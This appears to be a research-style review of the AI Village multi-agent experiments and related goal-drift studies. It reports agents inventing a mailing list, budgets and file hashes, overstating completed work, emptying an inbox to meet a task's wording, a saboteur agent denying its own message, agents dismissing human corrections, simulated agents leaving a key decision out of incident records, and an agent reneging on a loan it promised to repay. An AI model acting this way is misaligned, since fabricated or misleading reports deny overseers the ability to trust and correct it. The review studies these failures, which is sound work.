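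The second campaign's shorter duration may also have mattered. AI Digest tried to give both teams a similar number of running hours, and four hours each weekday for three weeks comes to about 60, close to the first campaign's 66. But donors can also come across a fundraising page when the agents aren't running, and a page open for three weeks is up for fewer evenings and weekends than one open for more than five.

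None of this shows that the 2026 agents were good fundraisers. They chose a poor audience, and most of what they made was for visitors they did not yet have. Without those visitors, their 29-page website did little for the campaign, just as 73 Google Docs had done little the year before. The later models were much better at building things, and two of them could repair a site quickly. Neither campaign tested whether an agent can persuade a stranger with no interest in AI to give money, because the first mostly reached people who were already watching, and the agents in the second needed permission before approaching anyone else.

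### Thirteen volunteers for a park

Two months before the second fundraiser, the agents had a goal that depended even more on people, because the agents could not pick up litter themselves. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* covers the five weekdays from 9 to 13 February 2026, about 20 hours of running time. The agents searched city complaint records and picked Devoe Park in the Bronx, whose postal district had 260 litter complaints, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco.

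They then formally requested human helpers at both parks, and nobody answered. They spent hours on a Google Form for volunteers but could not work out which of them owned it or where the responses went. They also planned to advertise from Twitter accounts that turned out not to exist or to be hidden from the public. Meanwhile they wrote safety protocols for the cleanup and templates for collecting evidence of it, although they had no one to do the work.

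Most of the progress came from bearsharktopus-dev, a volunteer the agents had not asked, who offered to spread the word on Tumblr and later put together a group of four for the event. The agents' writing also helped a little. One San Francisco volunteer said the agents' article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. By Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, so the agents reasonably postponed the Mission Dolores event and concentrated on Devoe Park in the Bronx.

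The agents nearly sent volunteers for the Bronx cleanup to the wrong place. On Thursday, two days before the event, Gemini 3 Pro found that the agents' documents gave an address at Fort Independence Park, three miles from the correct site. The team corrected it across dozens of files. On Friday the agents found that the calendar file had the wrong date, an error they had already fixed once, and email filters quarantined many of their confirmation messages. By then the volunteers were making their own arrangements in the comments on the project's GitHub page, where one joked that the robots still had to figure out that everyone was coming on Saturday at noon.

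AI Digest ends its account on that Friday. It describes the recruitment of real people to clean a park as a success, but at that point they had only promised to come. The agents later published a toolkit for organizing cleanups, described as "based on real experience from AI Village's Devoe Park cleanup". This suggests that the event took place, but the description doesn't give the turnout or the amount of litter. A cleanup in Philadelphia on Thursday is better documented. After reading the agents' articles, bearsharktopus-dev went out to a local park unprompted and sent back a report with before-and-after photographs.

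## How agents keep or lose a goal

An AI Village agent rereads its goal before every action, so it is unlikely to forget the wording, but agents have still lost their goals. An agent may forget what the goal will require later, or keep preparing and never start the work. It may do what the wording asks but miss the purpose. Or it may do the obvious things, run out of ideas, and spend the remaining days on something else. A reminder from the organizers helps an agent that has forgotten something, but helps much less if the agent believes it is still preparing.

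AI Digest uses Claude models to write its summaries of individual goals and warns that these may contain mistakes. The summaries' dates and quoted messages are probably more reliable than their judgments.

### An experiment without its conditions

In September 2025 the organizers asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents worked on it for 30 hours over two weeks, according to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*. They decided to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, they planned 18 conditions, each showing a different combination of features to a separate group of people. Each condition had five scenarios, so the agents had 90 texts to write. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that the experiment needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet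 made up rooms, staff and time slots for it.

On the fourth day an organizer told the agents to plan something they could do with a computer and an internet connection, and to start on it. The organizers also made them drop their promises of payment, confidentiality and ethics approval. The agents cut the plan down to an online survey, which Opus 4.1 wrote. The survey asked participants for the last digit of their birth year. Opus 4.1 intended to use the digit to sort them into groups, but it never built the sorting step. When it exported the data on the last day, it found 39 responses and no conditions to compare.

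Tekofsky thinks the agents lost track of their goal while scaling the design down, and ended up treating a recruitment form as the experiment. This is the clearest case of forgetting in the Village. The word "experiment" was in every prompt, but the reason an experiment needs groups appeared only in the agents' own documents and notes. Still, dividing 39 people among 18 conditions would have left about two per group, so the original analysis would have failed anyway. Tekofsky also points out that students often make similar mistakes in their first experiments.

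The agents may also have blamed Google's software for errors in their own notes. Links to their shared documents kept failing, and o3 concluded that Google Drive links stop working after the sixth use. Tekofsky thinks it more likely that the agents cut off or garbled the links when they shortened their memories. The agents added the supposed bug to a list that was already taking up much of their time.

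### Preparation that takes over

On 18 July 2025 the organizers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit and test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's summary, *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, three agents independently wrote nearly identical frameworks and chose the same name. The summary says the group then refined task descriptions and scoring rules for two weeks, although its day numbers indicate that the organizers intervened after ten days. Binksmith wrote that the agents had spent almost all their time on Google Docs, and that he would love to see them "doing stuff".

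Claude Opus 4 immediately switched to building small web prototypes, each in about 25 minutes. It soon reported completing more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky found that it had done only a fraction of them. o3 noticed that a row had disappeared from the group's scoresheet. On Day 120 it started scrolling through the file's version history to find the row, and it was still doing so when the goal ended on Day 133.

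Like o3, GPT-5 habitually left its assignments to work on spreadsheets, and Tekofsky reports that both did this for weeks at a time. o3 persisted for two weeks in looking for one missing row, despite a scrollbar that kept jumping back, when it could have run another test in the meantime.

Kozobarich attributes such behaviour to the lack of a visible end point. An agent with an open-ended goal has to invent its own signs of progress, and often invents the wrong ones. In one case, the organizers gave the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a more practical scavenger hunt. Five minutes later the hunt included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones, and o3 was drawing a flowchart for the data. Each addition followed reasonably from the last, since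 a hunt needs locations, which have to be recorded, and a dashboard seems necessary to manage the records.

The same thing happened outside the Village, in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall that Kozobarich describes. Hall's agents had to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, and continued to do so after warning each other about it.

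### The debate week

In the first week of September 2025, the agents' goal was to form teams and debate each other while one of them judged. They completed ten debates. According to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, Binksmith told them on the second day to stop writing preparatory documents. On the third day he repeated the goal word for word and added that nearly all the "bugs" they had reported were their own misclicks.

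By the end of the week the agents had stopped debating and were cataloguing bugs. They built trackers, tested the reported bugs and wrote memos to get them fixed. They could not reproduce 48 per cent of the bugs, which Claude Opus 4.1 took as strong support for Binksmith's view. The other 52 per cent weren't necessarily real either, because the agents tested them with the same unreliable clicking that had produced the reports.

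The reminders probably failed because the agents had not forgotten the debates. An agent that believes its computer is broken has a reason to repair it before doing anything else, so the catalogue was in a sense another form of preparation. Work on it had also begun before the agents were given the goal it displaced. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* recounts that, in the free week before the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro announced a project to document the platform's "instabilities". During the human-subjects experiment that followed, o3 recorded 26 bugs, with GPT-5 helping most of the time. The agents therefore kept a goal that nobody had given them over many sessions and through several changes of assignment.

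### Keeping the wording

In December 2025 the organizers suggested that the agents clear their email inboxes as a side task. The original message, given in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), explained that people had written to some of the agents hoping to get in touch. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro archived all its mail at once. This emptied the inbox, as the task required, but did nothing for anyone waiting for a reply.

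A case from the spring of 2026 is less clear-cut. AI Digest records that the organizers asked each agent, in one message, to build its own interactive world, to consider what visitors might discover there and whether the world worked for them, and to keep adding to it all week. Two weeks later, according to AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's world had 1.26 million "secrets", which would take a visitor more than two weeks to see at one per second, day and night.

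The organizers were partly to blame, since they had asked for expansion. But the agent pursued the part of the request that it could count and neglected the visitors. It was also still expanding the world in a week when the official goal was research, while other agents did the research.

### After the obvious steps

The agents worked on the global poverty goal for 38 hours between 20 and 31 October 2025. Binksmith told them to work on nothing else unless they eradicated poverty first. They settled on a website that would tell people which benefits they could claim, and spent most of the first week trying to put it online. One attempt produced a site that only its maker could open, and another ended with a suspended account. Claude Opus 4.1 then built a separate working version that covered six countries and more than 15 programmes (AI Digest, *Reduce global poverty as much as you can*, 2025).

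Next the agents needed users. Reddit's security filter blocked every agent that tried to post there, so on 28 October they kept the goal but switched to email, writing to more than 50 organizations in a day. By the next day they had received only automatic replies and a polite refusal from Heifer International that they would later misrepresent. They sent follow-ups marked "TODAY ONLY" and wrote to more charities until they had used up their list.

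The lack of a reply is weak evidence about the quality of the website, because a charity may well need more than three days to answer an unexpected email. How the agents spent the time is more informative. No one was using the website, but on the last day several agents tried to repair its update process by adding two spaces to a line in a configuration file that held the address for automatic notifications. They tried to upload the correction seven times and failed each time.

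No team could have measurably reduced global poverty in 38 hours, so it would be unfair to judge the agents by the result. But they started with a plan that could plausibly help someone, and once they had finished its obvious steps, they did not find another. Tekofsky describes this as a general weakness of the agents of late 2025, which often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Other agents quit. Grok 4 was supposed to plan materials for the human-subjects experiment, but it could not get anything done and was playing a game by the eighth day. Kozobarich adds that when one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others tend to do the same.

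### What agents choose for themselves

Every few weeks, according to Kozobarich, the organizers let the agents choose their own goals. These weeks provide a rough baseline for what the agents do by habit when they have no assignment. In October 2025, however, Binksmith ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug tracking because the agents had done so much of all three.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent that week making generative art, which is drawn by a computer program, and finished six pieces. According to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), the online editor seemed to add stray brackets to the agent's longer programs. After several failures, the agent showed strategic persistence on a small scale by writing its code in a separate file and successfully copying it across through a small web page it had made.

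The others were less consistent. Claude Opus 4.1 began by researching online courses and then wrote a policy framework and a history of the Village, despite the rule against documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not automate its news service, so it compiled a digest by hand, with a script that an organizer had helped write. o3 built a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. According to AI Digest's timeline, it was still debugging the bot the following week, when it was supposed to be making a personal website.

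In December, when bug tracking was not banned, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro went back to it and compiled an "Atlas of Friction" with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". On the second day, Binksmith told them that they were particularly prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, and this time the correction worked. One of the agents concluded that the atlas rested on misinterpretations and that continuing would be "a waste of time". Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been present in September, when the debaters took correction less well, so the improvement cannot simply be credited to newer models. The correction did not last, and in February 2026, when Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get an email tool to work, it was again documenting the failures, as a study of what it called "the Friction Coefficient".

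That February week began with news that five people had turned up for the park cleanup in the Bronx on 14 February and filled six bags with litter, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). The organizers now encouraged the agents to choose a new goal and asked them to keep acting rather than wait or monitor. Most of the agents wrote about the Village. They produced a handbook with 46 sections and about 16,500 lines, and expanded a log of Village events from 55 entries to 487 in two days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which arrived midweek, wrote 52 essays about the failings of groups of AI agents. In the last essay, which was meant to bring the series together, the agent admitted that it had mostly not read the others.

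Some of this work was good. A dozen agents edited the event log at once without ruining it, because each reserved a range of entry numbers before adding anything. But according to AI Digest's second summary of the week, most of the Village spent most of a day on the log. The summary also quotes an agent that twice set out to look for gaps in the Village's projects and both times stopped after collecting preliminary data.

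These agents had no assigned goal to drift from, but their choices resemble what other agents had drifted into during weeks with assigned goals. This suggests that an agent loses its goal partly because it is drawn to an activity that is always available. Writing documents is the obvious candidate, because an agent can do it without a password, a reply or anyone else's permission. The organizers' request for constant activity must have strengthened the attraction.

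### Whether newer models stay on task

Tekofsky argues that the agents improved considerably over 2025. Agents from early 2025 often got stuck or distracted within minutes or hours, while those from late 2025 tended to stay on task longer. The main evidence comes from comparing models from the same company. o3 abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2 had shown neither failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro often despaired, but Gemini 3 Pro kept going. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completing 15 chess matches and 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8 of each.

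The chess and museum figures give the fairest comparison, because both agents had the same goal at the same time. But they measure speed and reliability more than staying on task, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rarely wandered off. The comparison of o3 with GPT-5.2 is more relevant to staying on task, but it is weaker evidence because the two models worked on different goals and spent different lengths of time in the Village. o3 had been there for more than six months by the end of October 2025. GPT-5.2 joined after GPT-5.1, which arrived in November, so it had had much less time to develop bad habits when Tekofsky published the review in February 2026. GPT-5, which joined in August, had the spreadsheet habit as badly as o3, so the improvement did not come steadily with each release.

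The runs of 2026 support part of the claim. No one has described a later agent that scrolled through a version history for two weeks, and the best agents could finish a piece of research in five days. But preparation still took time away from the work. AI Digest's *Challenge each other* reports that when the organizers asked the agents to challenge each other in late February, some competed while others spent the afternoon building toolkits for challenges that no one had set yet. During the fundraiser in April, the agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, and they adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". Kozobarich writes that they put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into reaching donors. As late as the autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 was counting downloads instead of getting its paper cited.

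These later lapses are harder to spot than o3's. The handbook was competent, and donors do want to know where their money goes. An observer can see at once that searching for a lost spreadsheet row wastes time, but has to consider the goal's purpose to see that making a good verification page does too.

### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

Researchers have also studied goal drift in controlled, repeatable experiments. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made a model the portfolio manager of an imaginary firm. The system prompt gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks had either high profits and high emissions or low profits and low emissions, so the agent could not pursue high profits and low emissions at once. Each step represented three months of trading.

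In one version, the agent spent 30 steps under pressure from news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy pension funds, but no message directly told it to change its goal. If it gave in, it received praise. In another version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for 2 to 64 steps as a means to its real one, then notice that it had reached a threshold and switch back.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier phase. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. Drift through action is then

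drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test),

or zero if the result would be negative. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which is how much more of the final portfolio remains in the wrong stocks than in the baseline. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs.

All four models tested, which are now obsolete, drifted to some degree. With a plain statement of the goal, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, with the words "one and only goal", removed most of this drift, but it was not enough when the agent had to switch back from another goal. In that case, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right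 stocks, but after 64 steps under the hardest conditions it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction because it failed to sell the wrong ones.

The researchers then tested whether the goal fades because so much text separates it from the current step. They replaced the earlier phase with a single meaningless token (the unit of text a model reads), repeated to the same length. Drift fell sharply for nearly all the models, so distance alone could not explain it. Next they kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own responses with gibberish. The more gibberish in the agent's context, the more it drifted, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. But when they emptied the context and left the portfolio as it was,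 drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase.

That result is relevant to the Village, where the scaffold clears an agent's context after about 40 actions. Clearing the context should weaken the influence of recent behaviour. But the agent then reads its notes, and if these record three weeks of bug reports, they may well restore the pattern.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025. Its drift score reflects the current portfolio, so the score can return to zero after a lapse. If the whole budget is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks. All the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 steps under pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

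Most of the newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. The researchers gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had pursued another goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. The others generally put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings, much as the Village agents did only the obvious part of a job.

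Menon and colleagues also tested changing the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of the Claude model mostly switched. The Village's organizers change goals in a similar way, but also announce the change in the chat. Menon and colleagues' results depended heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones, most models recovered well from a bad history. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

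### What each method can detect

The trading experiment has a baseline, repeated runs, and a correct action at every step, all of which the Village lacks. These let the researchers rule out distance as the main cause of drift, which nobody could do from the logs of the debate week. They also let the researchers detect drift in an agent that appears to be working normally, such as one that buys the right stocks but keeps the wrong ones. Agents in the Village have no portfolio that would reveal this kind of drift.

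But the simulation offers the agent only two goals, both written by the researchers. The agent can choose the wrong stocks or keep its money, but it can't spend two weeks designing a better trading form. In the Village, the agents catalogued bugs without being urged to, and Binksmith urged them to stop. The laboratory score therefore misses preparation almost entirely, along with cases like the emptied inbox, where the agent satisfies the stated goal but defeats its purpose. The simulated runs also fit inside a single context window, so they can't show what happens to a goal after hundreds of rewritten notes.

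The work on inherited drift comes closest to the conditions in the Village, where each agent's prompt includes recent messages from the others. GPT-5 may have joined o3's bug tracking because it kept reading messages about the work, or because both models tend to use spreadsheets. To tell which, the organizers would have to run the same goal several times, with and without o3 in the chat.

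## How agents divide work and spread mistakes

Agents in the Village read each other's recent messages before every action, so a good idea or a mistake can reach the whole group within a minute. Both happened in May and June 2025, when the agents organized a public reading in San Francisco. They divided the work within hours, but later spent four days looking for a file that had never existed.

### The Resonance event

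After the first fundraiser, the organizers let the agents choose their next goal. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents proposed writing an interactive story together. The organizers hinted that this was a modest project for a team of leading models, so the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter. The resulting goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

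GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, *Resonance*, in the chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the text into Google Slides, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures with an image generator. o3 looked for a venue using a budget it had invented, though nobody had given the agents any money.

The division of labour was reasonable, but the agents were bad at passing their work on. Gemini tried to send a picture through the chat as a long string of text, which the chat cut off. It then emailed another picture to all the agents, and none of them used it. The organizers found the rest of the art on Gemini's computer after the event. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that o4-mini took over from GPT-4.1 on 22 May and announced that the draft was about 4,500 words long without ever having opened it. Binksmith told o4-mini to stop making things up, and Claude Opus 4 replaced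 it the next day.

The search for a venue took up most of the project. In 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four. The agents worked two hours per weekday, so they sent about one email every four and a half hours. One venue wanted at least $7,500. The Oakland public library had a free room, but it closed at 5.30 pm on Saturdays, and the agents planned to start at seven. When the library did not reply to their emails, Claude Opus 4 concluded that someone would have to phone, which it could not do. o3 insisted that it could make the call. A visitor in the chat offered to do it, then pointed out that the agents could book online. They tried this, but also began opening accounts with internet phone services in case they needed to call anyone else.

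On 10 June, eight days before the event, Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park without getting a permit, and concentrate on attracting people. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park. The agents had failed to settle on a location in almost four weeks, and without Binksmith's message they might well have had no event.

Inviting people went only slightly better. The agents made several sign-up forms that the public could not open, and o3 kept posting incomplete links until visitors taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody had signed up, until Claude Opus 4 checked the form and found eight responses.

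The organizers provided someone to film the event but left the agents to find a host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already found someone through a tweet. Larissa Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she saw the tweet on 17 June, the day before the event, and offered to help. Claude replied within 15 minutes. Schiavo sent three more emails, not realizing that the agents had stopped for the day, and received the slides at 6.08 pm the next day, less than an hour before the start.

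Schiavo read the story aloud, and the audience voted on what should happen at three points. After the first vote the next slide made no sense, so Schiavo asked the agents for help in the chat, and they repaired the slides while the audience waited. Afterwards the agents tried to order Schiavo a pizza but had no way to pay. A running group in the park, unconnected to the agents, then offered the audience its leftover pizzas.

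AI Digest counts 23 people, while its machine-written summary of the goal gives about 25. Schiavo writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. All of these are about a quarter of the target. The summary gives the project's length as 33 days, or 34 counting both the first and last day. The 26 days in the recap cover only the search for a venue.

It matters more that Schiavo, the host recruited on the last day, knew most of the audience and so may also have brought in some of them. The audience included a colleague, Schiavo's fiancé and other people interested in AI safety, although one person said they had flown in from Texas. The sources also differ on which agent deserves the credit. AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers* says that Claude Opus 4 set up much of the event. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the slides and a sign-up form, did most of the publicity and found the host, so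 it probably contributed at least as much.

### A contact list that nobody had made

Once the agents had settled on a park, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to advertise the event. o3 then claimed that the group had a mailing list of 93 people, but it had made up the list, along with an alumni group on Slack. When o3 told Claude to look up the list, Claude took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The agents recorded in their memories that they had the list, and all four spent the next four days trying to recover it. According to AI Digest, o3 also reported hashes, codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that did not exist.

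Visitors repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed. On 13 June Binksmith told them the same, adding that one of them had probably hallucinated it and the rest had then written it down. At some point Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the organizers' help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar list that also included three venues, and o3 added some local media outlets. After four days the agents accepted that there had been no list.

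Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, about a sixth of the project's running time. The belief may have lasted longer than the search. According to the machine-written summary, the agents were looking for the list on 3 June, a week before they chose the park, but the recap places the whole episode after that choice.

Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents accepted o3's claim because they tend to go along with what they are told. That explains how the belief spread, but it probably survived for several reasons. Claude's empty file made the claim look true, because an agent that finds an empty file with the right name will more readily conclude that its contents were lost than that it never had any. Binksmith's message shows that the agents thought they had lost some responses. No search could prove that the list didn't exist, since it might always be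 in the next folder. Each new session began with notes that mentioned the list, and each agent could see three others looking for it. This must have looked like confirmation from three sources, although all three had got the claim from o3.

The corrections also came through a channel the agents had some reason to distrust. Some visitors had helped them with links and bookings, but others had asked them to look at cat pictures or promoted a "Liberation protocol". An agent could not easily tell whether a visitor was right about the list or joking. This does not excuse the agents for doubting Binksmith, who ran the project.

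AI Digest contrasts the list with Gemini's art, which was real and useful, but Gemini stopped trying to share it and then forgot it. The organizers did not know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some does not. One difference is that o3 gave another agent a task along with its claim, while Gemini's picture arrived in an email that required no action.

AI Digest suspects that the venue search would have gone much better with a Claude model in charge. It eventually removed o3 for spreading false information over several months. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spread errors. Tekofsky reports that it complained of broken software so often that other agents began to doubt their own computers.

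### The event of June 2026

A year later the organizers set a similar goal, with no attendance target. On 8 June 2026 they told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to "Organize an event!" They gave eleven other agents, in a separate chat room, the goal of surprising each other. Claude Fable 5 joined the first group on the second day. The organizers also assigned Schiavo to help from the start, according to AI Digest, whose account of the week was again written by a Claude model.

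The early problems of 2025 hardly recurred. GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day", Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase of the Village's projects, and the group immediately merged the two ideas. Schiavo offered a choice of two venues and signed the rental agreement for The Fold, which holds about 150 people. By mid-afternoon the agents had a paid venue, a date and a sign-up page. AI Digest mentioned the event in its newsletter that night. By the next day 37 people had said they were coming, and the number later passed 70.

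The agents also checked each other's work. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue was on 26th Street, not 29th, before the error reached every flyer. Claude Fable 5, which had not made any of the materials, tested them as "Sam", an imaginary shy guest who knows little about technology and will not ask for help. It found an activity that left guests stuck, a sign with outdated times and a web page with broken code. The group fixed these problems the same day.

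On the day of the event the group lost Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had suspended access to the model after a US government export control directive. The other agents quickly divided up its duties, but they duplicated each other's work several times that day. When Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for two helpers, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote one. Just before the doors opened, Claude Opus 4.8 spotted two spam messages on a page that the organizers were about to project on the wall. Gemini 3.5 Flash was responsible for the page but had paused, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent from the other room that had been reading the group's chat, removed the messages.

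Fifteen people came. The agents performed by text-to-speech and often missed their cues. Claude Opus 4.8 was consolidating its memory when Schiavo called on it to open the evening, and took 69 seconds to respond. Kimi K2.6 needed two prompts for its first line and never delivered its part of the next demonstration. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini 3.5 Flash called it a utility knife, GPT-5.5 called it a piece of cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 called it a blank white rectangle. The agents had not copied each other, so anyone listening knew that they could not all be right, whereas their agreement on the contact list had hidden the error.

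The later agents prepared better and invented less, but the organizers had also removed the tasks the earlier ones had failed at. The later agents did not have to find a venue without money or recruit a host, and AI Digest's newsletter did much of their advertising, so we cannot tell whether they would otherwise have spent June 2026 writing to libraries. The lower attendance does not show that they were worse at organizing, since an event run by AI, like an AI fundraiser, was probably less of a novelty by then. Sign-ups were a poor predictor of attendance in both years. About 25 people came to the earlier event, although the agents had found only eight responses two days before, and 15 came to the later one, although more than 70 had accepted.

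### Whether a group does better than one agent

The clearest case of agents benefiting from each other's messages comes from a contest held from 18 to 22 August 2025, in which seven agents tried to complete as many online games as possible. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), a machine-written summary, reports that they completed three. Binksmith's count of zero, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, is more reliable because he compared the agents' claims with their screens.

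Some agents made progress at 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles together to make larger numbers. It suits agents because it needs only four keys and even random moves can get quite far. Claude Opus 4 discovered this and talked about it enthusiastically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already tried chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper without success, so it switched to 2048 and scored 3,076 points, slightly more than Claude Opus 4's 3,036. Both scores are lower in the summary, but the order is the same.

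Copying did not always help. Grok 4 briefly followed GPT-5 to Minesweeper, which neither could play. GPT-5 stayed with Minesweeper all week, apart from a day and a half on a scoresheet, and made no use of the others' news about 2048. A shared chat spreads whatever the agents announce, so its benefit depends on whether an agent has found something worth copying.

Tekofsky concludes that the copiers scored higher than they would have done alone. When AI Digest repeated the goal without letting the agents share information in the chat, they stuck with whichever game they had landed on first. This is a better test than most in the Village because it keeps the goal the same and changes something specific. But Tekofsky describes it in a single sentence and doesn't give the number of repetitions, the models or the scores. The test supports the claim that the chat changed which games the agents played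 more strongly than the claim that copying raised their scores.

To support the remark that a single agent usually does about as well as the whole Village, Tekofsky says only that AI Digest ran "a few experiments" in which one agent pursued a Village goal. Tekofsky does not say which goals these were, how many times each ran, which model worked alone or how effectiveness was measured. If the single agent was always the best model available, a tie means that the weaker agents added nothing, but if it was an average one, the group may have held back its strong agents. Tekofsky suspects that strong agents do get held back, and gives the contact list as an example.

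The result is still plausible. Much of the work on the 2025 event had to happen in order, since the agents could not advertise a venue before choosing one, and adding three agents would not make a library reply sooner. A group also has to share files, avoid duplicate work and read everyone's messages. Running four agents costs roughly four times as much as running one, so a tie is a poor result for the group.

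Researchers outside the Village have compared the two arrangements more carefully. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 260 configurations, varying only the organization of the agents and the ability of the model while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. As the title indicates, a group is less useful when a single model is already strong. But groups can do much better on some tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that in a Google study of financial analysis, a group with a coordinator performed 80 per cent better than a single agent, and a group that worked in parallel without a coordinator performed 57 per cent better. The two publications may describe the same research, so they should not count as independent evidence.

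The Village usually has no coordinator, and many of its goals do not divide neatly into parallel parts. The 2026 event came closest to having a coordinator, because Schiavo asked for specific things and told the agents when they were in each other's way. When Schiavo asked them to remove duplicates from their planning files, they reduced the files to a single operating document.

### When agreement counts as evidence

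Kozobarich argues that when several agents reach the same interpretation, the group begins to treat their agreement as evidence. In one incident, the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents decided the people were trying to deceive them and cited their logs, which showed only that they had searched. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that described the day as the moment when the agents learned to trust their collective experience over official statements.

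Agents can also talk each other out of something true. In 2026, a group of agents built a role-playing game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed to the message and gave its timestamp, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologized for spreading unverified information. In the same game, DeepSeek-V3.2 interpreted GPT-5's untidy indentation as a coded reference to eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out because of this.

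Kozobarich connects these incidents with two studies. In one, agents discussed checkable facts with other agents that offered persuasive false evidence, and later remembered the false claims as true. In the other, *Agents of Chaos*, two agents correctly rejected a suspicious request, but both relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and then treated their agreement as a second check.

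One simulation shows how a group of agents can go wrong even if none of them invents anything. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, five agents ran departments of an imaginary service company after an outage at an important customer. The finance agent wrote that the cause was "release timing" and left out the decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent built on that note and also left out the decision, and the operations agent then marked the job as being monitored. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none changed its account. The company's final records showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a review and a credit.

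A single agent that went through the same scenario, with the same random starting values, did not make this mistake. The Village lacks this comparison. But the author had first tried several other scenarios in which the group behaved well. For instance, when all the agents could see one lasting document, they edited it together. The simulation therefore shows that dividing the work can cause such an error, but not how often it does.

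In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's goal in the Village was to earn as much mana as possible. Mana is the play money used on the betting site Manifold. The agent started with 500 mana and borrowed 5,000 more from a user through Claude Opus 4.5. On 5 August it said that it absolutely intended to repay the loan. Two days later it refused, and it bet that it would not repay in order to make a profit, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

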